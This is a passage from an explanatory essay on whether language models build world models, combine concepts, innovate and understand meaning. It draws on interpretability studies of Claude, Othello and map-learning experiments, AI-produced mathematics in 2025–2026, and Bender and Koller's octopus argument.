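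They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on a network with random weights, so the low error rate depended on what the network had learned, not just on the probe. Simpler probes, which used only weighted sums of the activity, did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later explained why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Simple probes also work when they are trained with those labels.

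In the key test, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the network's activity so that one square appeared to have different contents. They then compared the moves the network favoured with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, the network's original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors per position. After the change, the average fell to 0.12. For 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

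The unreachable positions are the strongest evidence, because no legal sequence of moves leads to them, so the network could not have found the right answers by remembering what usually follows a similar sequence. The mechanism claim is false of this network, because it represents the board that the moves are about and uses that representation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello task with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. But Othello is a tiny domain with exact rules, so findings from a network trained on 20 million games may not generalize much to one trained on web pages.

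### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network can also predict well without a coherent model of its world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. Legal next moves are therefore poor evidence that a program keeps track of the board. This objection applies less to Othello, where an untrained network nearly always chooses an illegal move.

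The researchers proposed two stricter tests. The model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation, and different continuations after two that lead to different situations. They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some transformers learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and some from random routes.

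| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Treats the same situation alike (0 to 1) | Tells situations apart (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

By the first two measures, all the networks seem to have learned Manhattan's street layout. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, but it often failed to recognise that two routes had led to the same intersection. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Even the best network, the one trained on random routes, produced streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting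 map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the strange streets.

The difference showed up when the networks had to handle detours. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, the network trained on shortest routes reached the destination legally only 8% of the time, down from 99%. The network trained on random routes still succeeded 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns. Random routes probably helped because they pass through the same place from many directions and on the way to many other places.

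These results qualify the Othello finding but do not overturn it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues also tested the original Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed both tests and played nearly perfect games after forced detours. A second one failed, although the two had looked similar under earlier methods. It had been trained on a much smaller set of championship games. So next-token prediction can produce a coherent internal model, and whether it does depends partly on the training sequences.

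Later work by Vafa and colleagues, which found that a network trained on orbits had not learned Newton's law of gravity, also tested networks on Othello. The researchers gave positions arbitrary labels, trained networks further on a few of them, and checked whether two games that had reached the same position received the same label. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708. Learning the game had not helped the network treat equivalent games alike in a new task. A network may therefore use an internal board to choose moves without using it to learn something else.

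### From Dallas to Austin

Language is harder to study in this way than a game, because there is no complete list of the things a text might be about. Single neurons are also hard to interpret, since one often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic therefore built a second network, the *replacement model*, to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they trace which features influence which others and draw the result as a graph. The graph is a hypothesis about Claude, which they test by changing the features in Claude itself.

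In one example, Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features hardly changed the Texas features.

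They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. For places that are not US states, some swaps needed a stronger change to the network's activity.

This is good evidence that Claude used an internal state for Texas to answer the question. But the graph also shows a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the explanations a critic and a defender might give for "Austin" were both partly right about this prompt.

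### Two-step questions that models get wrong

The Dallas case shows that a model can take two steps internally, not that models usually do. Many models can name the performer of "Imagine" and can say who John Lennon married, but fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews this gap and reports that models often retrieve the linking fact, here "John Lennon", but don't use it in their later layers.

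One explanation is that the model works out the linking fact too late to use it. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models first work out this fact and then use it for the second step in later layers. A transformer passes through its layers only once for each token it produces, so if the layers that could look up Lennon's wife come before "Lennon" becomes available, the model can't complete the second step. Writing "John Lennon" down solves the problem, because the name becomes part of the context and the model can use it from the first layer onwards. This helps explain why models do better when they reason in writing.

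How often the internal route works depends on the kind of question. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) tested 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types. It found substantial evidence for the first step across many types, but strong evidence for the whole route in at most 23% of the 52 types, where the route appeared in more than 80% of cases. According to the paper, these results may be a lower bound, since a model might also use routes that the method could not detect.

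A model may also answer a two-step question correctly from memory, since many texts mention Lennon and Yoko Ono together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by using invented facts. For example, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, then asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No text links this Kevin to Python's creator, yet models often answered correctly without writing out the steps. They also succeeded when the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. It is unclear from the experiments, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, whether larger models are better at this.

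Together, these studies are strong evidence that language models sometimes combine facts internally. They also suggest that the Dallas graph is a favourable case rather than a typical one.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues used rhyming couplets to test whether Claude, which produces text one token at a time, plans ahead. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise until the last word and then choose one that rhymed.

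The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which set up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude wrote a line that led towards "habit" instead. Changing the features had an effect only when the researchers did it at the line break, which suggests that Claude chose the word there.

The researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases. For a first line about the moon's gentle light, Claude had originally written a second line ending in "night". With the "rabbit" feature inserted, it wrote about light falling on the path of a lone white rabbit.

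The experiment is consistent with the output claim, since Claude still produced one token after another. But it shows that a model can produce one token at a time without considering only the next word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some words.

### Changing one part at a time

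Another experiment comes closer to systematicity, the ability to reuse the same parts in different combinations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the thing it applied to (smallness) and the language of the answer. Then they changed one group at a time:

| Part changed | Replacement | Claude's answer |
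|---|---|---|
| Operation | "synonym" instead of "opposite" | A word for "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Concept | "hot" instead of "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Another language's features | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. We would not expect this if the model had only a collection of word patterns specific to each language. The parts were not entirely independent of language, though, because English seemed to be the default for the answer. The researchers also had to make the synonym features six times as active as in an ordinary prompt to change "opposite" to "synonym", which pushed the network well outside its normal state.

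The evidence from arithmetic is more mixed. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one path to estimate the sum as roughly 92 and another to determine that the last digit is 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95. The second path relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums, so part of the mechanism is a lookup, much as it is for a person who has memorized those sums.

Claude also uses the same table outside ordinary sums. It can predict the year of a citation to the journal *Polymer* by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, so volume 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude can evidently use remembered sums as part of a general procedure, so "it just looks things up" is too coarse a description.

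When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it incorrectly said that it had used the usual school method of carrying the 1. A model's description of its methods therefore can't replace examining its internal computation.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes chosen from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what Claude does. For the other three quarters, the graphs don't show whether Claude uses the same kinds of mechanism or something much closer to loose association.

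The replacement model also only approximates Claude. Where the two differ, the researchers add a correction they can't interpret. They also take Claude's attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. This hid an important step in the experiment on opposites, where the features for "opposite" acted partly by changing those patterns.

Changing features in Claude itself reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The method holds part of the network at fixed values, so some effects on other features match the graph automatically. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers. An answer of "Sacramento" is better evidence than a fall in the activity of an intermediate feature.

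### Counting characters on a curve

Some of the things a language model tracks have no obvious name. In fixed-width text, for example, each line has to break before it gets too long, but a model receives tokens rather than letters and has no view of the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break the line in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Alexander used this example in his argument about levels of description.

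Gurnee and colleagues found that the network adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running total as a position on a curve in its activity. As a line grows from 40 to 41 characters, the activity moves a little way along the curve. Different features respond to different stretches of the curve, and the researchers compare them to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular place. Attention then "twists" these curves, which lets the network estimate how far the text is from the edge.

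This mechanism computes a quantity that is not given in the input, so a table of word counts would describe it poorly. The study shows that prediction can lead a network to develop elaborate internal geometry. But line length is a property of linguistic form, not of what the words are about, so the study only indirectly supports the view that such networks represent the world. The ability also varies between models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested line breaking in openly available models and found that size alone does not determine how well they do it.

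### Concepts a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examines the concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it does. Its method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction in the network's activity for each token in the vocabulary. Strengthening the activity along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later in the text. The method averages this effect over 1,000 varied prompts to separate a general tendency to say "spider" from the effect of the same activity in one particular sentence.

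To swap two concepts, the researchers exchange the amounts of activity along the two concepts' directions. If the activity measures 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", they change these to 1 and 5 and leave the rest alone. In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers using the lens. When they swapped "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

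The researchers tried such swaps on 50 two-step prompts. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This test is much less selective than a single graph, though it still uses prompts with a known linking concept.

Swapping the linking concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. The model had apparently used "spider" before it computed "8". If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", so that the swap only exchanged one answer for another, both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

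A model can also use the same state to answer different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" in a model's state changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle numbers elsewhere, or its states for numbers may not match the directions for single words.

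Much of a model's work goes on without these states. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and gave it different tasks. In one example, they exchanged the states for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties:

| Task | Number states in the lens | Effect of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text at the same width | None | The line breaks in the same place |
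| Give the number of characters in a line | Present | The answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Present | The answer changes from F to S |

All three tasks require the model to track the line's length, but it uses a state for the number only when it has to report or reason about that length. Similarly, after a swap from Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

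The researchers also removed the ten strongest of these directions at each position. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while most predictions of ordinary text stayed the same. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative, but it fell sharply on translation, analogies and decoding shift ciphers. Performance on mathematical problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

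These results partly support both sides. Critics are right that a model can produce a lot of fluent text without the states it uses for flexible reasoning. But when a question requires the model to connect ideas that the text does not connect, interfering with those states changes or ruins its answer. The comparison with a "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic tested its own models, whose weights are not public. Other researchers can apply the lens to open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one.

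### Finding the combination itself

The experiments with Texas, spider, rabbit and France show that models retrieve concepts and use them in further steps, but these are all familiar concepts with words of their own. To meet the fourth of the five conditions for combination, researchers would have to find a state in the model that represents something like the peeled apple and show that it causes the answer "white".

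The experiment on opposites comes closest to showing how a model combines concepts. The features for "opposite" and "small" jointly activated features for "large", and changing either part changed the result. But "large" is a familiar opposite of "small", so Claude may have retrieved a known relation, whereas it would have to work out a description of a chocolate frying pan.

The Jacobian lens has difficulty with combined concepts because each of its directions corresponds to a single token. The idea of a "prompt injection", a hidden instruction that hijacks a model, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. The researchers have begun to derive directions for whole phrases but think their methods need improvement. They also point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three.

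A convincing test would have to separate the combined concept from its parts. Researchers could let a model read "peeled apple", then remove the separate states for "peeled" and "apple" from its later layers and ask about the colour. If the model still answered "white", the information would have to come from somewhere else. The model might have stored only "white" for later use, so researchers would need to ask more than one question. Suppose the remaining state also led the model to say that the fruit will soon turn brown and no longer needs washing, and that swapping that state with the one for a peeled carrot changed all of these answers in the right way. That would be strong evidence that the model had formed a concept of the peeled apple.

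## The view that models recombine human knowledge but do not innovate

A third position in the debate is that language models are *cultural technologies*, rather than just autocomplete or intelligent agents. Cultural technologies, such as writing and libraries, give people access to what other people have learned. On this view, a model can rearrange human knowledge in new and useful ways, but it doesn't find out about the world for itself.

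### A technology like print and markets

The view comes mainly from the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models to print and the internet, which pass information on, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also transform it. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, which is useful although it leaves out nearly all the detail. A model similarly condenses an enormous body of text, which lets people do things they couldn't do with the text alone, such as turn ornate prose into plain language. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's responses.

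Farrell and colleagues contrast models with people and other animals, who perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their ideas when new evidence comes in, and think of new goals. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do the same, but they deny that large models do, or that making them larger will change this. Shalizi (2025), one of the article's four authors, calls models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

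This view includes the training and output claims but doesn't depend on the mechanism claim. A model could use an internal state for Texas and still contain only information that people have written about Texas. The view is a weaker version of the novelty claim because it allows that models can produce new combinations, but not new discoveries.

It is less clear how much the view rules out. Farrell, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, describes human culture as a treasury of templates, conventions and stereotypes, and thinks people might achieve a lot more by combining these in new ways. The 2025 article suggests that models might help find patterns across human knowledge that no individual could see. Nobody would have known such a pattern before, even though it came from recombining what people had written.

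### Choosing a teapot to draw a circle

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) report the main experiment behind this view in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They use "imitation" broadly enough to include some generalisation. For example, someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. "Innovation" requires an inference that goes well beyond what people have already learned, or a new exploration of the world.

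The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. In the innovation task, they described a problem to solve without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass, and offered three objects. For the circle, these were a ruler, which is often found with a compass but doesn't help, a teapot, which has a round bottom one can trace, and a stove, which is irrelevant. In the imitation task, they asked which of the same objects goes best with a compass. The models answered each question six times, once for every order of the three objects.

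| | Imitation: which object goes with the usual tool | Innovation: which object does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

All five models did worse than people at innovation, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored far below the 33% expected from guessing. It had evidently learned to choose the associated object. Yiu and colleagues conclude that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

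The results for GPT-4 support that conclusion only weakly. It scored 9 points below the children, which is less than two standard errors, so it may not have been worse than them. The three OpenAI models scored from 9% to 76% although none had physical contact with the world, so lack of contact can't explain most of the older model's failure. The task also doesn't require discovering anything about the world. Texts describe teapots as round and describe tracing round objects to make circles, so a model could find the answer by combining two familiar ideas. All five models date from 2023 or earlier.

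A second experiment comes closer to what Gopnik means by finding out about the world. An earlier version of the paper, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), describes a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. Some versions need only one block, and others need a combination. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. When the researchers gave language models written records of the children's trials, the models struggled to answer questions about how the machine worked. Nobody could have read about this machine, which makes it a better test than the teapot. But the models didn't choose any of the trials, so the experiment tested how well they drew conclusions from evidence, not how well they gathered it.

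### Which recombinations count as new

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which help clarify what "innovate" could mean. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in "chocolate crocodile". *Exploratory* creativity produces something new within an existing style or set of rules, such as a new fugue. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For example, Arnold Schoenberg wrote music without a home key, and nineteenth-century mathematicians developed geometries in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines is false. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before.

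Concept combination is recombination by definition, so recombining can't be an objection to models. If every new combination counted as an innovation, GPT-4 would have innovated in 2023, when it combined sets of six skills that, by the counting argument, had probably never appeared together on the same topic. Most scientists would never innovate if only a change of rules counted. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that solutions to open mathematical problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method that everyone had overlooked.

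A reasonable standard between these extremes is whether a combination solves a problem that capable people had tried and failed to solve. Mathematics is a good place to apply it, because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems and can check the answers. Gopnik's sense of innovation is partly independent of Boden's categories, though, because a child who discovers which blocks start the machine learns something new about the world without changing any rules.

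### Solutions that people had already found

In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

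This is what one would expect of a cultural technology. It was useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao considered such literature searches the most immediate benefit of AI for mathematics, but GPT-5 contributed no new mathematics.

The same mistake happened again that Christmas. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price posted what they thought was the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem by a language model. Within hours, another user found that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems marked as open. It had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The same month, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

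### A method from a distant field

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. This was the first AI result that mathematicians regarded as historically significant. Erdős had proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians believed he was right. The model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

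OpenAI published the result with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on its correctness and importance. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman also praised it. He announced in July that he was leaving academia to join OpenAI, but other mathematicians could check the streamlined proof in the companion paper. People improved the result within weeks. Bloom and three others then used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing conjecture.

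In Boden's terms, this was a combination of existing ideas, a new use of known methods rather than a new concept. Specialists had missed it for 80 years and then built on it. If it doesn't count as innovation, much admired human mathematics doesn't either. Farrell and colleagues could reply that they expected models to find connections between distant fields. That would be consistent with their article, but they would have to give up the sharp contrast between recombining knowledge and adding to it.

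Such announcements are hard to evaluate, partly because companies choose what to announce. OpenAI published ten more results in August 2026, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the company did not disclose how many attempts failed or how much guidance humans provided.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The research organisation Epoch AI designed a test that avoids this difficulty. Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without human guidance or internet access, though it could consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

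Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the results of 1 September, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra proved a conjecture about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of whole numbers. It also disproved a conjecture by Erdős and two colleagues about colouring networks so that connected points have different colours. They suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part was very nearly colourable with two. Astra proved that if the parts are close enough to two-colourable, three colours always suffice. Its elementary proof removes connections until two colours are enough, then puts them back while controlling where the third colour goes.

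In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. One of them dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property. It has 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible selections, including the empty one, and its largest number is half of 16. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also works, and its largest number is about 0.44 of 16. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The best earlier construction had reached a fraction of about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

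These results are hard to explain as retrieval, because none of the problems had a known proof when the test began. Astra solved the colouring problem in all six attempts, and on a first examination Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments. That much variation would be unlikely if the model were reproducing one partly memorized proof.

Such successes were also uncommon. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and Astra did not solve 63 of the problems. The requirement to use Lean may explain some of the failures. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

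It is still uncertain whether the solutions contain new concepts. The proof about totals uses standard linear algebra, and Bloom found it more natural to reinterpret the proof in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Adamczewski and Bloom say experts will need time to tell significant new ideas from repackaged ones. They also point out that the test measures problem-solving ability, while the harder part of much mathematical research is finding the right question.

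### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, written largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so it is hard to say how much people contributed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of its own problems, because some are so specific that they doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them. If they are right, this would bear on the part of research that Epoch AI's test leaves out. OpenAI did not answer a question about whether the model had posed any of the problems.

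About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The cause was a sign error in one paper that also affected two related ones, and the company revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in the proofs not checked in Lean.

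Some of the results clearly matter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or models had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through this release. Bloom had picked out these problems beforehand as difficult and interesting, so OpenAI's choice of what to publish can't explain their importance.

A Lean proof guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have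 found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

Many of the manuscripts are also hard to follow. A mathematician at Monash University said a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it incomprehensible. This matters for the cultural-technology view because human knowledge grows when people understand an advance well enough to pass it on and improve it. Millière and Buckner ask whether models can "lock in" their innovations by recognising and explaining how a new solution goes beyond earlier ones. So far, people, including Bloom with his lattices and the mathematicians who extended the unit-distance result, have done much of this work. But the quality of the writing varies. Hector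 Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better than before, so poor explanation may not be a permanent limitation.

Critics also question whether the results contain new ideas. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have constructed Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, fully rigorously. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes the claim and sees "little in the way of the new ideas that will be necessary". 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report, reports that Alpöge, now at Anthropic, claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. The summary mentions that researchers have verified the proof but doesn't name them, so the claim needs better confirmation. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the reported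 proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created. Her point about credit is fair, but it doesn't distinguish models from mathematicians, who also rely on other people's structures.

### A disputed discovery in biology

Mathematics is a weak test of the cultural-technology view. Gopnik and her colleagues doubt that models innovate mainly because models don't learn from contact with the world. Mathematicians need less of this contact than other scientists do, and a proof checker partly makes up for the lack of it by rejecting bad arguments, however plausible they sound.

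A finding in biology is closer to what proponents of this view mean by innovation. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of a Claude-based program searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look. One copy noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, a string of short repeats sat next to the gene for the enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

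The enzyme itself was not new. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claims only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein. But in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a University of Copenhagen scientist says his team had been sharing its research on the system with Claude and that the finding matches their work. Anthropic disputes this account.

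If Claude picked up the idea from those conversations, the discovery was cultural transmission, and the original researchers went uncredited. If Claude found the pattern independently, that would be good evidence of its ability, even if the Copenhagen team found it first. In Boden's terms, the idea would be new to Claude but not new in history. An independent discovery would also count against the claim that models only pass on what people have learned, since the DNA database contains a great deal that nobody has interpreted.

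Even on Anthropic's account, Claude applied a familiar concept, the CRISPR-like repeat, in a new place. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the results, though Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released. Nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic's early experiments, all carried out by people, suggest that scientists might be able to program it as they do CRISPR.

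## Whether combining concepts amounts to understanding

A system could find an unknown enzyme or prove a theorem without understanding what it wrote. The evidence about novelty therefore does not refute the meaning claim, that a model does not understand its words or mean anything by them. Whether the evidence about concept combination refutes it depends on what meaning is, which philosophers and linguists disagree about.

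### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument for the meaning claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. It has never seen the things they write about, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

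One day the octopus feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends detailed instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in much the same places as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may well accept it, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she means and can't help, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

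The argument's premise is that form alone cannot yield meaning. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate, which concern things outside language. To understand an expression is to work out the intention behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so in their view a system trained only on text cannot learn the relation. They compare it to a model that is trained on a vast number of Java programs, with no information about what the programs do, and then has to run one. They agree that this test would be unfair and say that is their point, because the training left out what the test requires.

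One claim the octopus story supports is that a system trained on form will eventually show that it doesn't understand. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" But the octopus had read only two people's small talk, whereas the web contains a lot about bears, sticks and knots, so a larger model could give A much better advice. Bender and Koller answer that more text won't help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

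A coconut catapult is a new combination of concepts, and a system that can work out what a new thing is like from its parts doesn't need a stored reply for every message. The evidence that models sometimes do this, with rare phrases and with sets of six skills, weakens the claim that the octopus must fail.

The other claim is that the octopus would not understand the messages even if it always fooled A. This follows from the definition of meaning and the premise about form, so good advice about bears can't refute it. Bender and Koller accept that, on their view, if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately between them, accurate translation would not require understanding. Anyone who rejects this has to dispute the definition or the premise.

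### Meaning as a place among other concepts

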